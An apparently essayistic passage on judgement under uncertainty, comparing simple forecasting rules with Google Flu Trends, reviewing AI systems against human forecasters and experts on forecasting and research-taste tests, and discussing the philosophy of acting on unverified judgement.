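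One comparison tested a simple rule and Google Flu Trends on years after those used to build Google's model. Google's engineers had picked 45 search terms out of 50 million and combined them to estimate the percentage of US doctor visits that were for flu. They fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007, and its estimates for the following year had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that correlation is a poor measure of accuracy, because predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

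In 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak, which spread in the summer, while the flu in its training data had peaked in winter. Google responded by increasing the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, possibly because news reports prompted healthy people to search for symptoms. Google revised the system twice more and shut it down in 2015.

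Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's flu predictions with a rule that repeats the latest official figure. If 3% of visits were for flu last week, the rule predicts 3% this week. They used every week for which those predictions exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten regions that the CDC monitors.

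The rule needs an official count, while Google built its system to estimate flu from searches. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday, so anyone estimating flu on a Tuesday would have had to repeat a figure a week older. The CDC also revises its figures later, and the main comparison used the final versions, which nobody had at the time. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the first published figures, for the weeks where they were available, the average error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A regression that adjusts last week's figure with two fitted numbers had a lower average error than either, 0.24, but the rule was closer in more than half of the weeks.

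The paper partly credits the rule's success to having no adjustable numbers to overfit. But the rule passes on any random error in last week's count, and on the final figures the regression did just as well. The paper also tests a rule that repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier. That rule has no adjustable numbers either, yet its error was 0.73, nearly twice Google's. Using last week's figure seems to have mattered more than simplicity.

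*Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) responds to four commentaries published with the paper. In one of them, Castle cited cases in which complex models had adapted to change better than simple ones, and argued that forecasters can prevent overfitting by keeping only predictors with extremely strong statistical support. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied that she gave no evidence that this works, and that Google's model had overfitted even though Google had cut 50 million search terms to the best 45. With that many candidates, some will match past data by coincidence.

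Castle also worked out that when the average level of a series shifts and the forecaster doesn't notice, the rule that repeats the latest figure has no bias in the next period, because that figure already includes the shift. The formula that was optimal before the shift is biased because it still relies on the old average.

Moss, along with Ben Taieb and Taylor, suggested averaging several models so that their errors partly cancel. The authors doubted that this would help with a shock that none of the models predicted. Ben Taieb and Taylor also thought that machine-learning models trained on many datasets might predict better than simple rules even when conditions change, and the authors agreed that this was worth testing.

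Another worry was that relying only on the latest figure might work badly over longer periods. The reply therefore tested forecasts that add some of the latest trend:

forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before)

Setting *a* to 0 gives the original rule, and setting it to 1 means assuming that the latest change will repeat in full. A value of 0.44 worked best on data from 2004 to 2007 and was then tested on the later years.

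| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average error relative to the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Last week plus 44% of the latest change | 0.17 | 8.7% |
| Last week plus all of the latest change | 0.19 | 10.4% |
| Last week's figure | 0.20 | 9.4% |
| Regression on last week's figure | 0.20 | 9.8% |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 19.8% |
| Always predicting zero | 1.80 | 100% |

The best method in the table is a slightly more complex rule with one fitted number, a. Every value of a between 0 and 1 gives an error between 0.172 and 0.198, so the exact value hardly matters. The results are good evidence that forecasters should try last week's figure before building anything elaborate. A model could use both searches and last week's figure, so the results don't show that searches are useless.

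### Stable and unstable worlds

Gigerenzer explains such results with the stable-world principle. Complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while simple rules can do better when the future may differ from the past in unexpected ways. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) gives chess and Go as examples of stable problems.

In business and economics, simple rules have sometimes predicted better than experts or statistical models. In a 1998 book, Sherden concluded that economists beat simple rules at predicting government spending, which is steady, but lost to them on interest rates, which are volatile. On economic growth the two were about equally accurate. Managers at an airline told researchers that they treated customers who had bought nothing for nine months as inactive. This rule misclassified 23% of customers, against 27% for a standard statistical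 model. At a clothing firm the figures were 17% and 25%, but at an online CD shop the two methods tied.

The AI-written proofs of October and November 2026 also fit the principle. Mathematics is about as stable as a subject can be, because a valid step stays valid and a proof checker can confirm it at once. But the proofs show that even a stable world can include problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

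*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the principle confuses complexity with slowness to adapt. The researchers trained neural networks by meta-learning, which means practising on thousands of small tasks to get better at learning new ones. A language model wrote the tasks, such as predicting someone's weight from the calories they eat, and the researchers checked that the tasks resembled real datasets. After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, but its predictions change as it receives new examples. A complex model can therefore adapt quickly, and in principle it could make as much use of last week's figure as a simple rule does. However, the study mostly measured how closely the networks matched people's answers in laboratory experiments, and did not test them on a shock like swine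 flu. AI forecasts of political and economic events test the principle more directly.

The principle is also hard to apply in advance. Flu looked stable from 2003 to 2007, so an engineer applying the principle then might well have chosen the complex model. A single hospital can face both stable and unstable problems, since broken wrists look much the same every year, while a new virus may resemble nothing in the records.

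### Success in the environment or good use of resources

In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) defends ecological rationality, the view that a rule is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it, whether or not it obeys the laws of probability. On this view, a hospital can have good reason to use a simple rule even if computing power is free, because a complex model may be less accurate.

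The rival justification is resource rationality, which holds that a reasoner is rational when it makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation. In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis describes such a reasoner as thinking until the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the extra effort. For example, a doctor might estimate a risk by recalling similar patients. Suppose the estimate from n patients has a variance of 9/n, and the effort of recalling each patient counts as 1 on the same scale. The sum of variance and effort is 10 for one patient, 6.5 for two, 6 for three and 6.25 for four, so the doctor should stop at three, although the estimate is still rough. Researchers have used resource rationality to explain some of the biases that Tversky and Kahneman described. Anchoring, for instance, can result from a sensible method of adjusting a first guess when further adjustment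 takes effort.

Saving effort does not explain the flu result, because Google had plenty of computing power and still did worse. But ignoring information may not have been the best strategy either. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves that take-the-best and tallying are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. A prior is what a reasoner assumes before seeing the data, and no amount of data can change an infinitely strong one. With a very weak prior, the same models behave like ordinary regression. In the paper's simulations, models between the two extremes did best, which suggests that giving weak evidence a small weight is better than ignoring it.

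Combining the two Monday forecasts can give a lower expected error than using either one alone. If the two methods' errors are independent, the analysts can give the flexible model a weight of 5/14 and the crude rule 9/14. The expected error is then 5 × (9/14)² + 9 × (5/14)², or about 3.2, compared with 5 for the crude rule alone and 9 for the flexible model alone.

Finding the right weight, or the right strength of prior, takes knowledge of the environment. Analysts can estimate the weight by checking forecasts against data they held back, but the best weight may change if the environment changes. Parpart and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that ignoring information is valuable in itself, but a crude rule may still be the best choice for someone who can't tell which weights to use.

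Resource rationality has its own problems. Kwisthout and colleagues showed that approximating an ideal calculation can be as intractable as doing it exactly, and Davis notes that heuristics with no connection to Bayesian inference sometimes beat approximate Bayesian methods that use the same resources. Working out the best trade-off also takes effort. A doctor who first calculates how many patients to recall may spend more time on that than on recalling them. Lieder and Griffiths, who developed the theory, reply that people rarely have to do this calculation because they have already evolved good ways of deciding in most situations.

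### Choosing which rule to use

Predicting that this week's figure will match last week's works well for flu, but a toy shop that forecast sales this way in the first week of January would order far too much stock. Using the figure from the same week a year earlier is quite sensible for toys but terrible for flu. Someone has to choose a rule that suits the environment, and that may be as hard as the original problem.

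The meta-learning study does not offer a way round this, because Jagadish and colleagues did the matching themselves. They sorted tasks, each a choice between two options described by several features, into three sets and trained a separate network on each. The network trained on tasks where the features were ranked by importance relied mainly on one feature, much like take-the-best. The network trained on tasks where it was clear only that each feature counted in an option's favour weighted the features about equally. The third network, which had neither kind of help, used a weighted mixture. Nobody programmed these strategies into the networks, and people use the same ones under the same conditions.

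Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, studied the matching problem mathematically. Their environment is a list of situations, each with some satisfactory actions. A toolbox contains several simple heuristics and a rule that selects one for each situation. A toolbox's score is the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action. Even with ten kinds of event and ten actions, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes. Rich and colleagues proved that finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a given score is NP-hard for any score above zero.

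The problem remains NP-hard even if there are only two actions, and even if a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. A process that makes one small improvement at a time can also get stuck, because when a single event, action or situation changes, a toolbox that fit its environment may need to be completely rebuilt to fit again.

As with diagnosis, these are worst-case results, and they assume that P ≠ NP. Real environments may be much easier. Rich and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who relies on that possibility should identify what makes those environments easier. The results also concern searches through an enormous number of possible toolboxes, but a hospital with three candidate rules can quickly score them all on records of 1,000 past evenings and keep the best.

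Evolution could plausibly have given people good heuristics for problems their ancestors faced repeatedly, such as catching a moving object. However, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that the hardness result applies to evolution too, because random variation and selection are still a kind of search, and adding cultural evolution doesn't change that. Evolution could have produced good heuristics by luck, but they compare this explanation to explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that the coin was fair. A better explanation would identify something about the world that made success likely. Evolution also offers little guidance on new problems, such as whether to let an AI system rank patients.

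A hospital can avoid searching for a rule by copying one from a successful neighbour. Somebody still has to find the rule first, and how well it works may depend on the neighbour's patients or staff. The neighbour may also be successful for reasons unrelated to the rule. If every hospital copies the same rule, nobody will learn whether an alternative would have worked better.

Learning from feedback means recording how well each rule predicts and switching to whichever has the best record. This works when outcomes arrive quickly and often, as they do for weekly flu figures, but short records are misleading. If 20 rules guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a 68% chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right. The historian Allan Lichtman's rule for US presidential elections, which counts points for and against the party in power, got fewer outcomes in 40 years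 than a forecaster of Monday arrivals gets in three months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues counted it as right every time since 1984, including Donald Trump's win in 2016. In 2024 Lichtman used it to predict a win for Kamala Harris, who lost.

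## How well AI systems judge uncertain questions

Lichtman's rule produces one forecast every four years, while an AI system can produce hundreds in a day. Researchers can therefore score the AI system's judgement much sooner, as long as the questions eventually get answers. Most of the systems they have tested run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. These networks are heuristics, but researchers have to measure their performance to find out whether they judge well.

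### Shortcuts inside language models

Researchers can record what the individual units of a neural network, called neurons, respond to. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) did this for language models doing simple sums, and sorted the neurons by the rough rule each seemed to follow. One neuron, for instance, boosted answers such as "5", "05" and "005". A neuron like that cannot add on its own, but many of them together can pick out the right number. If one neuron boosts results between 340 and 350 and another boosts results ending in 7, 347 is the only result that both boost.

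The answer 347 is just as correct when it comes from a set of hints, but the hints may not work for new cases. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length, whereas hints that work for three-digit results may be useless for ten-digit ones.

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda, whose student politics made her sound like a feminist. Many people judged it more probable that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, gave a language model versions of this problem with the name changed, and it never made the mistake in 100 trials.

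Mukherjee and Chang then disguised the problem. The model read a short paragraph about a hobby and was given the writer's name. It had to say whether the writer was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also the hobby. It chose the second answer, which cannot be the more probable one, 73% of the time. When they reminded it that anyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one, it corrected itself. The model had apparently learned the answer to a famous puzzle but did not reliably apply the rule behind it.

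In another version, the rate of this mistake rose to 96%, but that figure is weaker evidence because the question was ambiguous. It asked whether the paragraph was more likely to have come from, say, an accountant or an accountant who gardens. This could mean which description is more likely to be true of the writer, in which case "accountant" is always at least as likely as "accountant who gardens". But it could also mean which kind of person is more likely to write such a paragraph. Suppose 10 in 100 accountants garden, and each of them has a 20% chance of writing it, while each of the others has a 1% chance. A gardening accountant is then far more likely to write it than an accountant picked at random (20% against 2.9%), so a model that read the question the second way would have made no mistake.

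Mukherjee and Chang distinguish two kinds of heuristics. Models absorb some from human writing, and so use them whether or not they suit the task. They use others when a task is too big to work through. The Linda results seem to reflect the first kind. In a number-guessing game, however, models worked through the problem exhaustively when they could and switched abruptly to simple rules when the load became too heavy, much as a resource-rational reasoner would.

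These findings are about the models of 2024, and current ones are far more capable, but some crude biases have survived. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked recent models which of two research proposals an expert would prefer, and found that swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers removes this bias, but the models with the biggest swings tended to score worse even after this correction. When the models saw examples of earlier verdicts, they often relied on a rule such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

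A system can also form a sensible belief and then act on it badly. During the 2026 football World Cup, 56 AI agents bet on matches while Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing such agents, recorded their reasoning. In 24% of bets, the agents went against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. This can be rational. If an agent thinks a team has a 60% chance of reaching the next round, and a ticket that pays a dollar if it does costs 75 cents, then the ticket on the opponent costs about 25 cents and is worth 40 cents to the agent. The sizes of the bets are a better sign of trouble, since 68% of the agents would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities.

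### Forecasts that events later settle

Most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events.

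In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, discards old or irrelevant articles and combines the forecasts of several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small difference that the test was too short to detect.

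AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that such questions suit a machine because they can be answered well by looking up lots of data and working out how often something usually happens. It found the market questions more informative, and Cassi's system now ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those too.

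Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the comparison a week later. The company has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts all came from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. In practice they discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and in earlier research teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment also doubted that the market questions demanded much judgement about novel events, citing one about whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts weakens with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

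### Bots against forecasters on the same day

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving its best human forecasters, called Pros, the same questions as AI bots in the same season. It also hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of ten leading bots, which it had picked using the other questions.

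On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots forecast a 70% chance of an event, the Pros forecast 80%, and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −13. A score of zero means a tie. Wilson (2026) published the latest figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
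|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then almost closed the gap with the Pros. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bot team's score rose from −14.8 in mid-2025 to −2.5 in spring 2026. In 2025, the team typically gave the actual outcome a probability 14% lower than the Pros did, and a year later the difference was about 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the whole spring tournament ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a small lead, but a gap like the one in 2025 is implausible.

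An average close to zero can hide differences in how often each side won and by how much. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in spring, and four of ten did so in summer. The bot team also included only the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the team scored −12.08, so a hospital that bought an AI forecaster at random could do much worse than the headline result suggests.

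On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, but the result changed some minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he called AI agents close to human performance. He has since been working with an AI forecasting company.

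### Beating the price

Good Judgment also objects that a system could get a respectable score by repeating the judgement of people who trade on prediction markets, and this objection needs a different kind of test. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market price for every market question, and a price of 36 cents on a one-dollar bet amounts to a forecast of about 36%. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was given.

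Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the systems add. ForecastBench takes the average squared error, adjusts it for the difficulty of the questions and converts it into an index with the formula (1 − √error) × 100. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, while perfect forecasts give 100. In August 2026 the market questions looked like this:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |
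| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The bottom two rows show that without the price, the baseline models did barely better than saying 50% every time. They improved enormously when given the price, but would have done better still by just copying it. These models are weaker than the systems competing for the top places because they lack those systems' tools, but many competitors also did worse than the price. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse.

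With so many entries, a few will beat the market price by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) do come out ahead if each is tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. If so, the best AI system and the superforecasters, who both saw the prices, added something to the market's judgement. The margins can't be large, because half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

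In a *Financial Times* test described by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 meeting they were 100% sure of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but one meeting is weak evidence that the superforecasters' extra confidence was justified. Under the Brier score, a 100% forecast scores only 0.0064 better than a 92% forecast when the event happens and about 0.15 worse when it doesn't, so it would take many such meetings to show that.

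Results from real betting are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but with enough traders, somebody will have a spectacular run by chance. A less dramatic but perhaps more informative result comes from the company FutureSearch, which let its AI bet a $100,000 portfolio where its forecasts differed from the market's. The portfolio was up 6% after about three months.

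### Questions that forecasting tests leave out

Forecasting tournaments favour questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, starts from the view that AI now equals or beats top humans on such questions and discusses where that skill might reach its limits.

A hospital board deciding whether to adopt a triage system needs to know whether waiting times will fall if it does, compared with what would happen otherwise. This is more useful to the board than an ordinary forecast of whether waiting times will fall next year. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions like the board's in about 2025, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual improvement but thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on these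 questions.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If hospitals tend to buy triage systems when they are in crisis, waiting times may well be longer in hospitals that buy one, even if the system doesn't lengthen anyone's wait. A hospital board deciding whether to buy a system wants to know its causal effect, but nobody can observe the same hospital both with and without the system over the same period. Researchers at the institute are addressing this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them check answers to causal questions, although success in a game may not carry over to hospitals.

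Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, that year at only 5%. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. This relies on the world staying stable, the same assumption that made Google Flu Trends go wrong. But because all AI capabilities rise together, the underestimates may be one error rather than many, and the forecasters may look better in future.

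Forecasts over decades are nearly untested, since nobody wants to wait for the results.

### Research judgement without an answer key

Some questions never get a clear answer, even in hindsight. A laboratory that funds one research proposal and rejects another will not learn what the rejected one would have achieved. Baig and colleagues therefore scored AI models by whether the models agreed with experts.

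Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals for research on AI safety and asked ten researchers in the field to grade them from 1 to 5. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher initially shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their grades in pairs and revise them, and kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, which raised agreement to 68%. Some of the earlier disagreements had been substantive, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Finally, they kept only pairs of proposals whose grades differed by at least two points. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree about which proposal was better 77% of the time.

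The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the worst about 41%. Even the 60% could be luck, because if all 19 had answered the 92 questions by tossing a coin, there would be about an even chance that at least one would reach 60%. But Fable 5 scored only 48% when it did little reasoning and 60% when it did the most, which is some evidence of real skill. Every other model scored within the range expected from coin-tossing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

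One might suspect that the models look bad only because the experts' answers are unreliable. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Assume that each pair has a truly better proposal and that every researcher independently picks it with probability r. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77

which gives r ≈ 0.87. A judge who was always right would agree with the experts 87% of the time, and a model that agrees 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. The unreliable answers hide some of the model's skill, but they hide more of the researchers'. All this depends on the errors being independent. If AI safety researchers share a prejudice about what good research looks like, a model could score badly by being right.

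The researchers were also short of time, spending 90 minutes grading 15 proposals and 60 minutes discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test may therefore measure first impressions of research, and a model would lose marks for judging proposals differently from a hurried expert.

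The models struggled partly because they dwelt on how well each proposal answered its question, although both they and the experts had been told not to. This problem may be fixable. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question.

Other tests of research judgement have different weaknesses but give similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from papers available up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same topics as the researchers but rarely proposed the same specific approaches. Similarity to published work is a poor measure of an idea's quality, because a brilliant proposal might match nothing. But expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals less likely to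 succeed than the real papers, and gave the lowest marks to those that matched no human paper.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models the goal and current results of a machine-learning paper and asked which of two directions to pursue next. The models often disagreed with the original researchers' choice, frequently preferring to scale up or generalise a result, and different models shared some of these preferences. Nobody knows whether the original researchers chose well, because they pursued only one of the directions.

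### Whether checkable questions get better answers

AI roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions whose outcomes were known within months. It trailed experts on research proposals, which had no outcome to check against. This fits the idea that AI judgement is more reliable where people can check it.

A plausible reason for such a link is that developers can train a system on questions with known answers and reward it for getting them right. Forecasting startups do something similar, according to Hindustan Times. They give a bot a snapshot of old data, ask it about events that have since happened, and rerun it with different instructions until it improves. Nobody can do the same for the long-term value of research proposals.

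However, two results are too few to establish the link, and they differ in much more than checkability. The forecasting tests compared predictions with events, while the proposals test measured agreement with people, so the experts' judgements in effect set the correct answers. This may partly explain why AI did worse than the humans on that test.

A fairer comparison would stay within one field. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement in AI research on problems where experiments give a measurable score. A model decided which experiments to run and how to interpret them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt at each of eight tasks. The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing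 as Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the original test, to reach the same result (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place on that test, but warns that the score may involve leaked information and that the test may mostly measure experimental design. Still, AI can evidently be very good at choosing experiments when results come back quickly, while the models in the proposals test struggled to guess which proposal an expert would like. The newer models leading TasteVal may partly explain the difference.

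The contrast supports the link but doesn't isolate it. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback for TasteVal so that a model could see when an approach had failed and try another. In the proposals test, it had only one chance to judge. Some of its advantage in TasteVal may therefore come from correcting itself during the task, which is little evidence of how well it judges before feedback arrives. Anthropic relied on feedback in the same way when it built automated researchers to fix failures in AI models, because each fix is tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person.

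*TastyBench* is a counterexample. It asked models which of two papers would gather citations faster. Anyone can count citations, so the answers are as easy to check as a weather forecast, but leading models of the time did badly. *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of a paper's worth, but that doesn't explain why the models failed to predict them. Checkable answers let people measure how good a system is and give developers something to train on, but a system may still do badly if nobody has trained it for the task or the outcome depends largely on luck.

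The board's triage system could do well on one part of its job and badly on another. The hospital can score the system's predictions of who will need intensive care within two days. The decision to put a frightened teenager ahead of a stoical pensioner is closer to the judgements about research proposals, and a good record on the predictions would be weak evidence that it was right.

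## Acting on judgement that cannot be verified

The hospital board may never find out whether it has its priorities right, and it still has to vote on Friday. A common argument for acting in that position has four steps:

1. Every check of a judgement relies on some other judgement.
2. Nobody can go on checking forever, so every chain of checks rests on something unchecked.
3. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it has consequences too.
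4. Anyone who faces a choice must therefore act partly on judgement that they have not verified.

The argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show that the judgement is true, that anyone should believe it, or that it is better than the opposite judgement. These gaps matter most to someone who cares about all the consequences of an act, however distant, but can foresee only a few of them.

### Why checking has to stop somewhere

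Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. If one person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and another checks by looking, the second person is using eyesight to test eyesight. A camera helps only if someone looks at the photographs. Even if machines read the photographs and recorded the result, someone would still have to look at the last machine. Evidence from successful predictions and from agreement between observers also depends on the senses, because people find out that a prediction came true by looking, and that others agree with them by listening.

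Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are basic, though he doesn't claim to have ruled out every argument to the contrary.

*Why Worry About Epistemic Circularity?* sets out the usual argument that the senses are reliable. A person's experiences indicated that certain things were true, and those things were true, so the experiences were accurate and are probably reliable in general. The argument is circular because the person had to use their senses to establish that those things were true. The circularity is easy to miss because neither premise mentions reliability.

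A fortune-teller who checked each card reading with another card reading could build up an impressive record in the same way. Such a record shows only that the source agrees with itself. It still has a little value, because if the second reading usually contradicted the first, the fortune-teller would have good reason to stop.

The regress only rules out verifying everything at once, so a doctor can still usefully verify a suspected heart attack with a blood test. The result depends on the laboratory's competence and the doctor's eyesight, but someone could check those too, one at a time.

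Foley (2009), in *Intellectual Self-Trust, Rational Belief, and Invulnerability to Self-Criticism*, concludes that inquiry always involves some trust in oneself, which no further inquiry can replace. He thinks this trust should have limits, and considers people rational if their opinions and methods can withstand their own most severe criticism. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* quotes his admission that someone could meet this standard and still be wrong about almost everything. An example is a brain in a vat that receives false experiences and cannot tell.

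The philosopher Roger Wertheimer reached a similar view by a different argument. Anyone who tries to work out how people ought to think has to think to do so, and must therefore treat the way they already think as evidence of how one ought to think. Wertheimer called this the Factunorm Principle, and Dennett quotes it in a footnote to explain why he looks for good ways of deciding by watching how he and his colleagues decide.

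But evidence can be outweighed. Most people first judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which breaks a rule of probability they accept once someone explains it. They use one judgement to correct another. The principle gives them a starting point but leaves every particular habit of thought open to revision.

In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), Crispin Wright tried to say which unchecked assumptions are acceptable. On one of his accounts, people are entitled to take something for granted if they have no sufficient reason to doubt it and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. On these terms, a doctor reading a chart can trust their eyesight but not a new blood test, because the hospital could compare the test's results with those of an established one. Wright's account therefore does little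 to excuse someone who could have checked but didn't.

### Acting without believing

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner has doubts, but talks himself out of them and sincerely comes to believe that the ship is safe. It sinks. Clifford blames the owner for believing the ship was safe without enough evidence, and would have blamed him just as much if it had arrived.

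William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that avoiding error is not the only aim, because someone who never believes anything without sufficient evidence will miss some truths. James thought that feelings may legitimately decide between two beliefs when evidence cannot, provided that the choice is momentous and unavoidable and both beliefs are real possibilities for the person. He ended with Fitzjames Stephen's image of people on a mountain pass in snow and mist, who will freeze if they stay where they are and may fall to their deaths if they take the wrong path.

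Clifford and James disagree more about belief than about action. Clifford accepted that people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, partly because acting gives them better evidence. The people on the mountain can take the left-hand path without believing it is safe. They may well be better off not believing it, since people who know they are guessing have a reason to test the ground and remember the way back. The shipowner lost any reason to inspect the ship once he had persuaded himself it was sound.

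Having no sensible alternative to a source of belief may be a good reason to rely on it without being a reason to think it reliable. In *Perceiving God*, Alston argued that if it is practically rational to form beliefs in a certain way, then it is rational to suppose that this way is reliable. Turri rejects his argument for this in *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Perceiving God*. The mountain pass example suggests why the step is doubtful. If only one path leads off the mountain, that is an excellent reason to take it, but it is not evidence about where the path goes.

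### When most of the consequences are unknown

People on a mountain at least know what they are trying to do and soon find out whether they have done it. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) considers choices that affect the distant future. For example, someone who gets up early might do more work, and there is a tiny chance that the extra work will include a book that people study for as long as they have studied Plato's *Republic*.

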